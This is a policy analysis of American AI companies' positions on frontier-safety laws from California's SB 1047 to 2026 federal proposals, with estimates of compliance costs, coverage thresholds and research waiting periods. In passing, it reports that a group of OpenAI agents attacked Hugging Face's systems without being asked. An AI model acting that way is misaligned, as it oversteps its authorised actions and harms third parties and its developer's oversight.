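The first serious American test came in 2024 with California's Senate Bill 1047, introduced by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire an outside auditor every year. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties.

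Anthropic wrote in July that it would support the bill if lawmakers amended it. It asked them to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models and to bar the state from penalising developers for poor precautions unless harm had occurred or was imminent. In August, lawmakers made many of the changes it had requested. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that he was not certain. Anthropic never formally endorsed the bill.

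OpenAI opposed the bill even after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should make such rules, and that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticise a single provision of the bill. Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also opposed it. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, because the original developer might be liable for what other people did with them. Musk supported the bill, although it would have applied to xAI.

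Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting.

The main argument in Kwon's letter would apply to any state law on frontier safety. OpenAI has since endorsed several such laws, so either it changed its mind about state regulation or it had other objections to SB 1047 that he left out.

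### Transparency laws in three states

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, left out most of what the companies had disliked. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about critical safety incidents, and protect whistleblowers. The law doesn't require audits or prohibit the release of a dangerous model.

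Amodei had asked for something very similar at the federal level in June 2025, when he opposed a Republican plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years and called for a national transparency standard instead. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he said that Anthropic already published this kind of information and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar policies. He wanted a law because companies might have less reason to keep publishing it as their models became more powerful. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it.

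OpenAI instead asked California to treat a developer as complying with state rules if it had signed the EU's code or a testing agreement with the federal government. Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, made the request in a letter to Newsom in August 2025. A year later, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) listed SB 53 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". But OpenAI did not endorse the bill while it was before the legislature, and welcomed it only once it was law.

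New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Anthropic took no official position. Jack Clark, one of its founders, worried that the state could fine companies millions of dollars for minor technical breaches, which he thought might endanger smaller companies. The sponsors replied that the bill did not apply to small companies.

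Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, after legislators agreed to bring it close to SB 53. The changes removed the prohibition on risky releases and lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic then both spoke in favour of it.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups with the California and New York laws as a transparency measure. Lehane and Amodei both say their companies supported it, but they said so afterwards, and the companies' accounts of earlier laws were rather generous to themselves. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei also says Anthropic helped to pass RAISE, although the company had taken no position when the stricter version went through the legislature.

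### Anthropic's proposals in 2026

At the start of 2026, Amodei was still asking mainly for transparency. Quartz called the remedies in one of his essays "unglamorous". It reported that he offered SB 53 and RAISE as early templates and warned that overreach would provoke a backlash.

In June he asked for much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explained that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what the risks would be or how to test for them, so a detailed law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He thought that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had alarmed security experts earlier in the year, had since proved that frontier models were a serious danger to computer security. He now wanted regulators to treat such models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft. A government agency or an authorised private tester would examine each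 one for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it judged the risk unacceptable.

This explanation leaves out Amodei's testimony of July 2023, in which he had already asked for compulsory testing before release and compared AI to aeroplanes. He may have decided soon afterwards that it was too early for such a law, but his request of June 2026 returned to a position he had held before.

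Anthropic published a detailed framework with the essay. According to The Decoder, it would apply only to the largest developers. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days, and hire at least one independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. Because a company might look for the most lenient evaluator, Anthropic proposed a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

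In September Amodei turned from testing finished models to how fast companies develop them. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was increasingly helping to build its successors, and in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had, without being asked, attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company with access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second needed government support, partly because competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust law.

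A month later Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. A company spokesperson said the bill represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). The bill kept the framework's safety plans, public reports and outside evaluators, but it gave the government a much narrower power to stop a model than Amodei had described in June.

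- In June the government could act on any "unacceptable" risk in the four areas. Under the draft, the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to threaten more than $1 billion in damage or death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
- The draft covered cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that escape their developer's control. Automated AI research, the fourth area in June, was not among the grounds for stopping a model.
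- Only the Department of Commerce could act, and according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington to order the suspension.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws on the same subjects, as the law firm Baker Botts explains in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

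Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already written a stricter bill that summer, later called the FRONTIER Act. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a blog post by thezvi that is highly critical of Anthropic, quotes a comparison of the two proposals by Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI. Bullock found Anthropic's draft weaker on emergency shutdowns and on the government's power to write detailed rules, but better on auditors, because auditors would be employed continuously and have better access to information.

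Bullock also suggested that the powers might be weaker because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse stronger ones. This was a realistic worry by October. In June President Donald Trump had signed an executive order on testing frontier models. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* argued that this officially voluntary programme worked as a licensing system with no published requirements, and reported that the administration had revoked public access to Anthropic's newest model over security fears. Amodei had already asked for protection against political favouritism in his June essay. Distrust of the administration could explain why the draft gave the decision to a judge and defined the danger so exactly, but not why automated AI research disappeared from the list. Amodei had just written that AI's growing role in AI research was one of his two main concerns.

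On 30 November, Amodei (2026) set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mynavi News reports them in some detail.

1. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model and when they start using it internally, as well as before release.
2. The government or an approved third party would test and audit models, and the authorities could stop a model's training, internal use or release.
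3. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access close to an employee's.
4. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait.
5. A model that reached a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards, or the authorities could stop the company from training or deploying it.

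Amodei also wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they had obeyed the rules. His principles therefore reversed the October draft on several points. They would let the authorities intervene much earlier, and they again made automated AI research a main target.

He promised to make advocating for such a law one of his top priorities. Bullock agreed with much of the essay but pointed out, in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, that the October draft was the only federal bill Anthropic had supported so far. He suggested that someone write the strong bill Amodei describes and ask Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.

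### OpenAI's proposals in 2026

In his September essay, Lehane called for mandatory national rules based on what a model can do. He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports, and shared ways to measure how close AI is to improving itself without human help. The rules would apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier, not to startups, and he said they should not be used to restrict open-weight models. He asked Congress to act before it adjourned and expected OpenAI to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but he did not endorse a particular federal bill.

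Lehane was more specific about California, where OpenAI endorsed four bills that had passed the legislature and were waiting for the governor's signature. SB 813 would set up a process for approving independent organisations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 would set standards for AI auditors. SB 1119 would protect children and teenagers who use companion chatbots, partly by requiring independent audits. AB 1864 would make companies that sell synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, screen orders for dangerous sequences. As he described them, none of the four would let the state stop the release of a frontier model, and AB 1864 would apply mainly to another industry.

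Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The timing fits that explanation, since OpenAI had just released GPT-6 Astra, which Lehane cited as evidence of how fast AI was advancing. But the legislature had already finished with the bills, so OpenAI's support could no longer affect their wording, only the governor's decision.

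Later that month Altman said OpenAI welcomed a federal framework, but that companies should not wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law. The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* reported that he thought international coordination was the clearest case where OpenAI would need the government's help. He added that OpenAI now writes safety cases before training runs it expects to make a model much more capable.

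In October he took a different tone, telling Politico that there was "a lot of daylight" between OpenAI and Anthropic on regulation, and that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. The Business Times' *Should accept some bad things happening* reports that he contrasted OpenAI's "lighter-touch regulatory stance" with the view that a single laboratory should control the technology to keep everyone safe. Anthropic's published proposals would give more power to regulators and outside evaluators, so that view is not a fair description of them.

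Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own principles a few hours after Amodei's essay of 30 November. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. It also proposed that a company show it has adequate safeguards before its models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first, the company would mainly have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

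A developer that had to show this would be writing something close to a safety case. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the post doesn't settle who would enforce the limits or what governments would do. The post is therefore a weaker request to government than Lehane's September essay, even though its limits on AI are more ambitious.

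OpenAI would base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A regulator could not use the measure until companies agreed on a common test and outsiders could check the results.

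### Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz

Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for AI modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the American brokerage firms it oversees. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and can fine them or expel them from the business. The industry has seats on its board, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. FINRA has real power because firms normally can't deal in securities with the public unless they join, and an AI body would have far less power if membership were voluntary.

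*The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports that Hassabis also supported Amodei's September essay. Meanwhile, Google and the chipmaker Nvidia were lobbying Congress to displace state AI laws. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides travelled to Texas at the industry's expense to meet executives and lobbyists from these and other companies. Google's lobbying is compatible with Hassabis's proposal if the new body is national and strong. If Congress displaced the state laws first and the body came later or never, frontier developers would have fewer rules than they have now.

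Meta has resisted regulation more consistently than the other developers. It opposed SB 1047 and refused to sign the EU code, although it called SB 53 a positive step. Musk has been harder to predict. He supported SB 1047, and Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he endorsed Amodei's September essay but said research was unlikely to slow down and companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. In December 2025 xAI sued California over a law that requires AI developers to disclose information about their training data.

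Nvidia sells chips to most of these companies, so it profits from their growth and has an interest in avoiding rules that would slow it. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that separate state rules would bring the industry to a halt.

Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and says it speaks for "Little Tech". It opposed SB 1047 and criticised SB 53 for regulating how companies develop AI when, in its view, the law should punish harmful uses. Even so, *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* (Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault, 2025) lists a national standard for model transparency and protection against catastrophic cyber and national security risks among the firm's nine aims. By the end of 2025, therefore, even a leading opponent of earlier bills supported some form of compulsory disclosure.

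### Political spending

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and other donors launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It backs candidates who favour light national rules over differing state ones. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta set up its own funds to support candidates friendly to the AI industry and said it would spend tens of millions of dollars.

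In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Some of its lobbying is unrelated to safety. In California it spent at least $90,000 in a year promoting policies that favour data centres.

Brockman gave the money personally, and OpenAI says that it doesn't fund such groups itself. But OpenAI now lists RAISE among the laws it has supported, while its president has helped to pay for a campaign against the law's sponsor. A donation is better evidence of a donor's views than an essay because it costs something, but a donor may support only part of a fund's programme. It is also unclear how much effect the donations have. Transformer's *A deal not worth making* notes that Leading the Future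 follows the example of a fund created by the cryptocurrency industry, and that there is little evidence that the earlier fund swung elections.

### The record and its pattern

| Proposal | Main requirements | OpenAI | Anthropic | Other companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal licensing or testing, 2023 | Approval or tests before release | Asked for licences | Asked for compulsory tests | IBM opposed a new agency |
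| EU AI Act and code, 2022–2025 | Risk assessment and safety measures | Sought to narrow the Act; signed the code | Signed the code | Google signed the code; xAI signed one chapter; Meta refused |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Safety plans, audits, no release of unreasonably risky models | Opposed | Sought changes, then gave qualified approval | Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed; Musk supported |
| SB 53, 2025 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Asked for other ways to comply; welcomed the law later | Endorsed before signing | Meta called it a positive step; Andreessen Horowitz criticised it |
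| RAISE, 2025 | As passed, also no release of unreasonably risky models; as amended, close to SB 53 | Supported the amended law | No position at first; supported the amended law | Andreessen Horowitz helped fund a campaign against its sponsor |
| SB 315, 2026 | Transparency | Says it supported it | Says it supported it | Google and Nvidia lobbied to displace state AI laws generally |
| Federal rules, 2026 | Testing and outside assessment; in some versions, power to block models | Called for mandatory rules; endorsed no particular bill in September | Proposed blocking power in June, a narrow version in October, a broad one in November | Hassabis proposed a body like FINRA; Andreessen Horowitz wants a transparency standard |

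Milder rules explain much of the companies' growing support for regulation in 2024 and 2025. SB 53 lacked the audits and the release prohibition in SB 1047, and Anthropic endorsed it after giving SB 1047 only qualified approval. OpenAI and Anthropic both came to support RAISE after legislators made it milder. But milder rules can't explain 2026, when both companies asked for more than SB 53 required. Amodei's November principles go well beyond SB 1047, which he had been unwilling to endorse two years earlier.

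The growth of the companies explains less. OpenAI's support for regulation didn't rise steadily as it grew. It asked for licences in 2023, then opposed a bill that didn't require them in 2024. Size doesn't explain the differences between companies either. Google, Meta and Nvidia have mostly been less willing to support binding rules than Anthropic, which was far smaller than any of them when it endorsed SB 53.

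The companies say they changed their positions because the risks became visible, and the dates of their public statements fit that account. Amodei's call for blocking power followed Mythos Preview, and the September essays followed the attack on Hugging Face and the arrival of Astra. However, Anthropic's draft bill came after all of these events and asked for less than its June framework, which visible risk alone does not explain.

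The threat of harsher laws also grew in those months. According to Mother Jones, lawmakers of both parties were proposing heavy taxes on AI companies and a pause in frontier development, and in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. A company that expects to be regulated anyway has reason to ask for rules it can accept, as Philip Morris did when its executives thought some law was coming. Visible risks and the threat of harsher laws both grew in 2026, so we can't tell from the dates alone which mattered more to the companies.

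OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for strict rules mostly in testimony and essays, which left others to write the law. But when they faced a strict bill, OpenAI opposed it and Anthropic asked for softer terms. When Anthropic wrote a bill itself, it gave the government less power than Amodei had called for in his essays. Anthropic's early endorsement of SB 53 is the best example of support for a specific bill, but that law mostly required things Anthropic said it was already doing.

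## Would these requirements keep rivals out of frontier AI?

American laws and proposals on frontier safety mostly apply to very large developers, so a typical start-up would have no new duties under them, but a well-funded laboratory trying to catch the leaders would have many. Whether the rules keep rivals out therefore depends on where lawmakers set the coverage threshold (the level of computing power, revenue or spending above which a law applies).

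### Which developers the rules cover

Most thresholds start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Several add a test based on money.

| Rule or proposal | Compute or capability test | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $100 million in training compute |
| SB 53 (California) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue for the full duties |
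| RAISE as amended (New York) | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| EU rules for the most capable models | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | None |
| Anthropic's proposal, June 2026 | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue, or more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development |
| US executive order, June 2026 (voluntary) | Result on a classified test of cyber capabilities | None |

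SB 53 also puts lighter duties, such as reporting critical safety incidents, on developers that meet the compute threshold but earn less than $500 million.

A rule based only on training compute can cover quite small companies. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations then takes about 6.9 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, not counting staff or failed experiments. Many start-ups can raise that much. A model with 10²⁶ operations would cost about $139 million, but that figure falls as computing gets cheaper.

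*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes this as perhaps the most common criticism of SB 1047's compute test. Lawmakers responded by adding the $100 million test. On the figures above, a fall of just under 30% in the price of computing would bring the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations below $100 million.

A compute test can also miss dangerous models. OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024, the month the governor vetoed SB 1047. It was a small model that beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill would almost certainly not have covered it. Developers would also have to know whether to count the compute they use to generate training data or restart a failed run. Some might adjust the count to stay just under the threshold, and regulators would then have to audit how they train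 their models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather base coverage on a company's size, for example its yearly spending on AI research. They estimate that only five to ten American firms produce frontier systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* likewise says that few companies are above Anthropic's threshold.

A revenue test exempts most start-ups because they earn far less than $500 million, but it can also exempt a large company. A laboratory that spends $1.5 billion a year, has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sells nothing yet would escape the full duties of SB 53. Anthropic's proposal would cover it because of its spending.

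The spending test makes sense for safety, because a model can escape its developer's control or be stolen before it earns any revenue. The test would also cover the laboratories most likely to challenge the leaders. Under Anthropic's proposal, a company can probably avoid the duties only by staying too small to compete at the frontier or by finding a much cheaper way to train.

### What compliance might cost

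Besides requiring regular risk reports and an independent evaluator, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would make a covered developer publish a safety framework and a report on each model that is materially more capable in a dangerous area. The developer would also have to test its security regularly against outsiders and insiders, and certify each year that it had followed its safety framework.

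Suppose this work takes 50 specialists at $500,000 each, plus $15 million for evaluators and security testing, for a total of $40 million a year. These figures are invented, so the last column shows the burden if the true total is ten times higher.

| Company | Yearly AI research spending | Burden at $40 million | Burden at $400 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, if a law covered it | $50 million | 80% | 800% |
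| Smallest laboratory covered by the spending test | $1 billion | 4% | 40% |
| Leading developer | $20 billion | 0.2% | 2% |

The start-up could not afford either cost. The laboratory could afford the lower one, especially as it would probably do some of the testing anyway. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models, put the cost of training the most capable ones at over $100 million and projected that a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Investors willing to risk that much are unlikely to withdraw over another $40 million, but some might over $400 million. Whether the requirements would keep rivals out therefore depends on how much work regulators demand.

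Waiting for permission to release a model could cost a developer more than the paperwork. A developer that spends $1 billion a year spends about $82 million in 30 days, and one that spends $20 billion a year spends about $1.6 billion. Neither would lose all of that during a 30-day wait, because staff could work on the next model, but both would also lose sales. The cost of delay grows with the company, unlike the cost of writing a report, so large firms gain no obvious advantage unless newcomers have to wait longer.

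### Small start-ups

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, immediately attacked Amodei's November essay. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argued that regulation aimed at laboratories with large legal teams lets established companies write the rules and "close the club behind them".

Under the June thresholds, a video start-up would have duties only if it trained a very large model and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on research. Le Pogam's argument is more useful as a warning about who will write the rules and how they could affect companies that hope to become frontier developers than as a description of what the average start-up would face.

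Start-ups that buy access to frontier models could still be affected. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled a market in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing firms. A minimum safety standard made the companies invest more in safety, but a strict one lowered their profits and could drive the provider out of the market, leaving its customers without the model they had built on.

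The loss would be smaller in a market with several providers, where customers could switch. Tsoy's model also covers everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, not catastrophic risks. In the model, start-ups could also benefit from a safety rule for providers. When a provider invests in safety, all its customers have fewer accidents to pay for, but the provider does not collect the full value and may therefore invest too little. A rule could correct some of that, at no direct compliance cost to the start-ups.

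### Well-funded laboratories just behind the leaders

Entering late may handicap a laboratory that has to comply more than being smaller does. The leading companies already have staff who write safety frameworks and test for dangerous capabilities, and they know the evaluators. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that in October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assess its models and safety practices.

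Anthropic's framework would give developers six months after a law passes to start working with a qualified evaluator, though Anthropic admits that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist". If there were three good evaluators, each able to examine two developers properly, and the law covered eight developers, two would have no evaluator. Under one of the framework's enforcement options, the government could then forbid those two to release further models until they had a proper evaluation. The shortage of evaluators would shut them out even if their models were safe.

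The framework also suggests ways to reduce the shortage. Governments could fund evaluators or pool money from the industry to do so, help new organisations start, assign the best evaluators to developers at random, or do the evaluations themselves. Random assignment would especially help newcomers because it ignores existing relationships. But the framework offers these measures as options, while the six-month deadline is part of its main recommendation. A law that kept the deadline but dropped the funding would be much harder on second-tier laboratories.

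Deadlines for reporting incidents matter to smaller companies too. Anthropic proposes 15 days. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the federal FRONTIER bill would allow only 72 hours and would require a report even when a loss of control had hurt nobody. A large company can keep people on call to investigate incidents, while a smaller one may have to take engineers off other work.

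Compliance could also help a lesser-known laboratory. A bank that knows little about its new model may trust the model more after an independent evaluator has examined it, much as foreign buyers trusted American meat with a government stamp. The laboratory benefits only if it can get the evaluation as quickly as its competitors can.

### Open-weight developers

When a company sells access to a closed model, users send their requests to computers that the company or a partner controls. The company can check those requests for signs of a planned cyberattack, block an account, or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model never sees the requests that people send to their own copies, and it can't delete those copies even if it removes the files from its own website. Users can also retrain a copy so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

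Several parts of Anthropic's framework assume that the developer keeps control of its model. In extreme cases, the government could require a developer to restrict access to a model already in use, which the publisher of an open-weight model cannot do. Regulators would also take a model's "active safeguards" into account when judging its risk. Suppose an open and a closed model are equally good at finding security holes, and a filter on the closed one blocks 99% of harmful requests. The closed model might pass, but the open one would have to be safe without a filter, because an attacker would run a copy with the filter removed.

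The same legal requirement can therefore be much harder for open-weight developers to meet. They have to do nearly all their safety work before publication, including testing what happens when a hostile user retrains the model. This does not show that the law is unfair, because a dangerous model is more dangerous when nobody can monitor or withdraw it.

Lawmakers could ease the burden on open models without exempting dangerous ones. A developer might first offer a model through its own servers and publish the parameters later if it saw little misuse. Cloud companies that run copies for customers could do some of the monitoring. In comments on California policy, LawAI recommended combining compute thresholds with exemptions and different levels of duty, which could spare weaker open models. The EU already exempts open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they are in its highest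 risk class.

Anthropic's financial thresholds would exempt smaller open-weight developers, but a company of Meta's size would have to comply. If the rules led Meta to stop publishing its best models, companies that sell access to closed models would gain even if no competitor left the market, because a good free model limits what they can charge. Losing that model could matter more to customers than the cost of safety reports.

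### Foreign developers

The EU's rules apply to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, wherever it is based. American states can enforce their laws fairly easily against a foreign developer with customers and offices in the United States, but they have much less power over one that publishes a model from China and has neither. Such a developer could ignore an order that a domestic rival would have to obey, so the rules could leave it with lower costs than American firms. If the government barred non-compliant foreign models from American customers, the safety requirements would instead work as a trade barrier.

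American and Chinese developers depend on one another as well as compete. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese laboratories train on the output of American models, adopt techniques that others have proved, and read what American researchers publish.

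If American companies held back finished models for six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have six months' less new material to learn from. ChinaTalk therefore expects such delays would probably preserve the gap between them and might widen it. American companies would lose some revenue, but their Chinese rivals would not necessarily gain it. These estimates depend on how much Chinese laboratories learn from following American ones, and would be too optimistic if Chinese laboratories could make most of their progress alone.

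### Who would bear the waiting period?

Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. This would restrict a company's own research but not its sales. Freedom Bunker reports that he compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating too far. Anthropic has started its own trial of a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", it will not use the model for such research, except for safety work.

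How much time a company loses depends on how much the new model would have helped. It can go on using the previous one during the wait, so

days lost = W × (1 − 1/g)

Here W is the length of the wait and g is the speed of research with the new model divided by the speed with the old one. If the new model makes research 25% faster, g is 1.25. During a 60-day wait, the company does work that would have taken 48 days with the new model, so it loses 12 days.

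| Length of wait | 25% faster research | Twice as fast | Five times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.8 days lost | 7 | 11.2 |
| 60 days | 12 | 30 | 48 |
| 90 days | 18 | 45 | 72 |

The wait would matter little while each new model helps with research only slightly more than the last, but it would matter much more as AI takes over the research. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI as without it. The gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller, so the left-hand column is probably closer to present conditions.

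The risk researcher Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude would come between the start of rapid self-improvement and the most dangerous capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total only 84 days, and under the formula the time actually lost would be even shorter.

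For competition, the most important detail is which models trigger the wait. Suppose the wait applies only to a model that is better than anyone else's, and a second laboratory is 90 days behind the leader. If the leader lost 30 days on each new model, its rival would catch up after three. The rival's next model might then be the best in the world, and the rival would have to wait instead. A rule like this would tend to bring the companies closer together if it covered them all, but a rival below the coverage threshold could overtake the leader.

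The wait could instead apply to every model above a fixed level of capability. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing in a way closer to this, as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above such a level. The follower would reach the level 90 days after the leader and wait just as long, so it would still be 90 days behind. This would protect the leader's position at home without increasing its lead.

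A follower might benefit in another way if the leader sold its new model to the public during the wait. Unless the law also restricted customers, the follower could use that model in its own AI research before the leader could.

Anthropic might not be the leader that has to wait. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last one ranks first on an index of coding ability. A company that had just lost the lead would benefit from a wait that slowed the new leader.

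The wait would not bind a Chinese laboratory unless China adopted one too. If it delayed the leading American laboratories by 30 days per model and Chinese progress did not depend on theirs, a gap of six to seven months would close after about seven models. ChinaTalk expects that limits on American research methods, such as the use of AI to automate research, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. Amodei himself says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead, so a long wait that bound only American companies would still be a considerable risk for them.

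### Falling thresholds and growing queues

Small rivals are exempt under today's thresholds, but that could change. Anthropic wants a government agency to review the criteria at least once a year. It also suggests that a capability test may make sense later, because developers may learn to train dangerous models with less computing power.

Congress could let the agency make such changes itself. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a statute can contain a general definition while an agency writes and updates a more detailed one. Similarly, American pesticide law counts as a "pest" any organism that the head of the responsible agency declares to be one. The agency would normally have to publish a proposed change and invite comments, but companies with lawyers in Washington are better placed to comment than a start-up that has never dealt with the agency.

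A change could also raise the threshold and release companies from their duties, but safety gives regulators a reason to lower it. A model that can help make a biological weapon is just as dangerous when a company with 20 employees and little revenue trains it. The exemption for small competitors is therefore hardest to defend in the cases that worry regulators most, so a start-up can't count on keeping it.

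Critics have an even stronger case about approvals. The system in *Certified Safe*, which is based on how the United States certifies aircraft, would require permission before training, an agreed list of tests during training, and a check of the results before release. A queue could form at each step. The companies that negotiated the first lists would know what the regulator accepts, while a newcomer might have to ask repeatedly. *Certified Safe* itself lists regulatory overhead as one of the five main challenges.

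Approval periods can also grow. According to the same proposal, the US Food and Drug Administration had 60 days to reject a new drug under a 1938 law, and 180 days after Congress strengthened the law in 1962. The change followed the thalidomide disaster, so the longer period may well have been justified. Still, a laboratory budgeting for a wait of 60 to 90 days would have to allow for a longer one, particularly because Amodei would let the regulator extend it. Delay may also have helped keep new plants out of the American cement industry after 1990.

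President Trump's executive order of June 2026 shows how a mild rule can favour companies with government contacts. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* reports that the order asks agencies to set up a voluntary system in which a developer gives the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Whether a model counts as a frontier model depends on a classified test of its cyber capabilities. A newcomer cannot run that test itself to find out whether the government will want to see its model, but a company that works with the agencies regularly has a better chance of guessing.

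Anthropic's framework includes some protection against favouritism. It would require the agency to hold equally capable models to the same standards and let developers challenge its decisions in court through a fast procedure. A court could overturn a decision that treated a newcomer worse than an established company, but it could do much less for a laboratory that had been treated equally and was still waiting for an evaluator.

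## Is the charge of regulatory capture against AI companies right?

People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture usually mean that the companies want safety laws that would put start-ups out of business. The public record contains little evidence for that claim. Some proposals could still protect the leading companies from well-funded challengers. There is better evidence that companies have used their influence to keep laws weak.

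### The accusation

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that Sacks was replying to a post by Jack Clark. Sacks also called the company "principally responsible" for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging start-ups.

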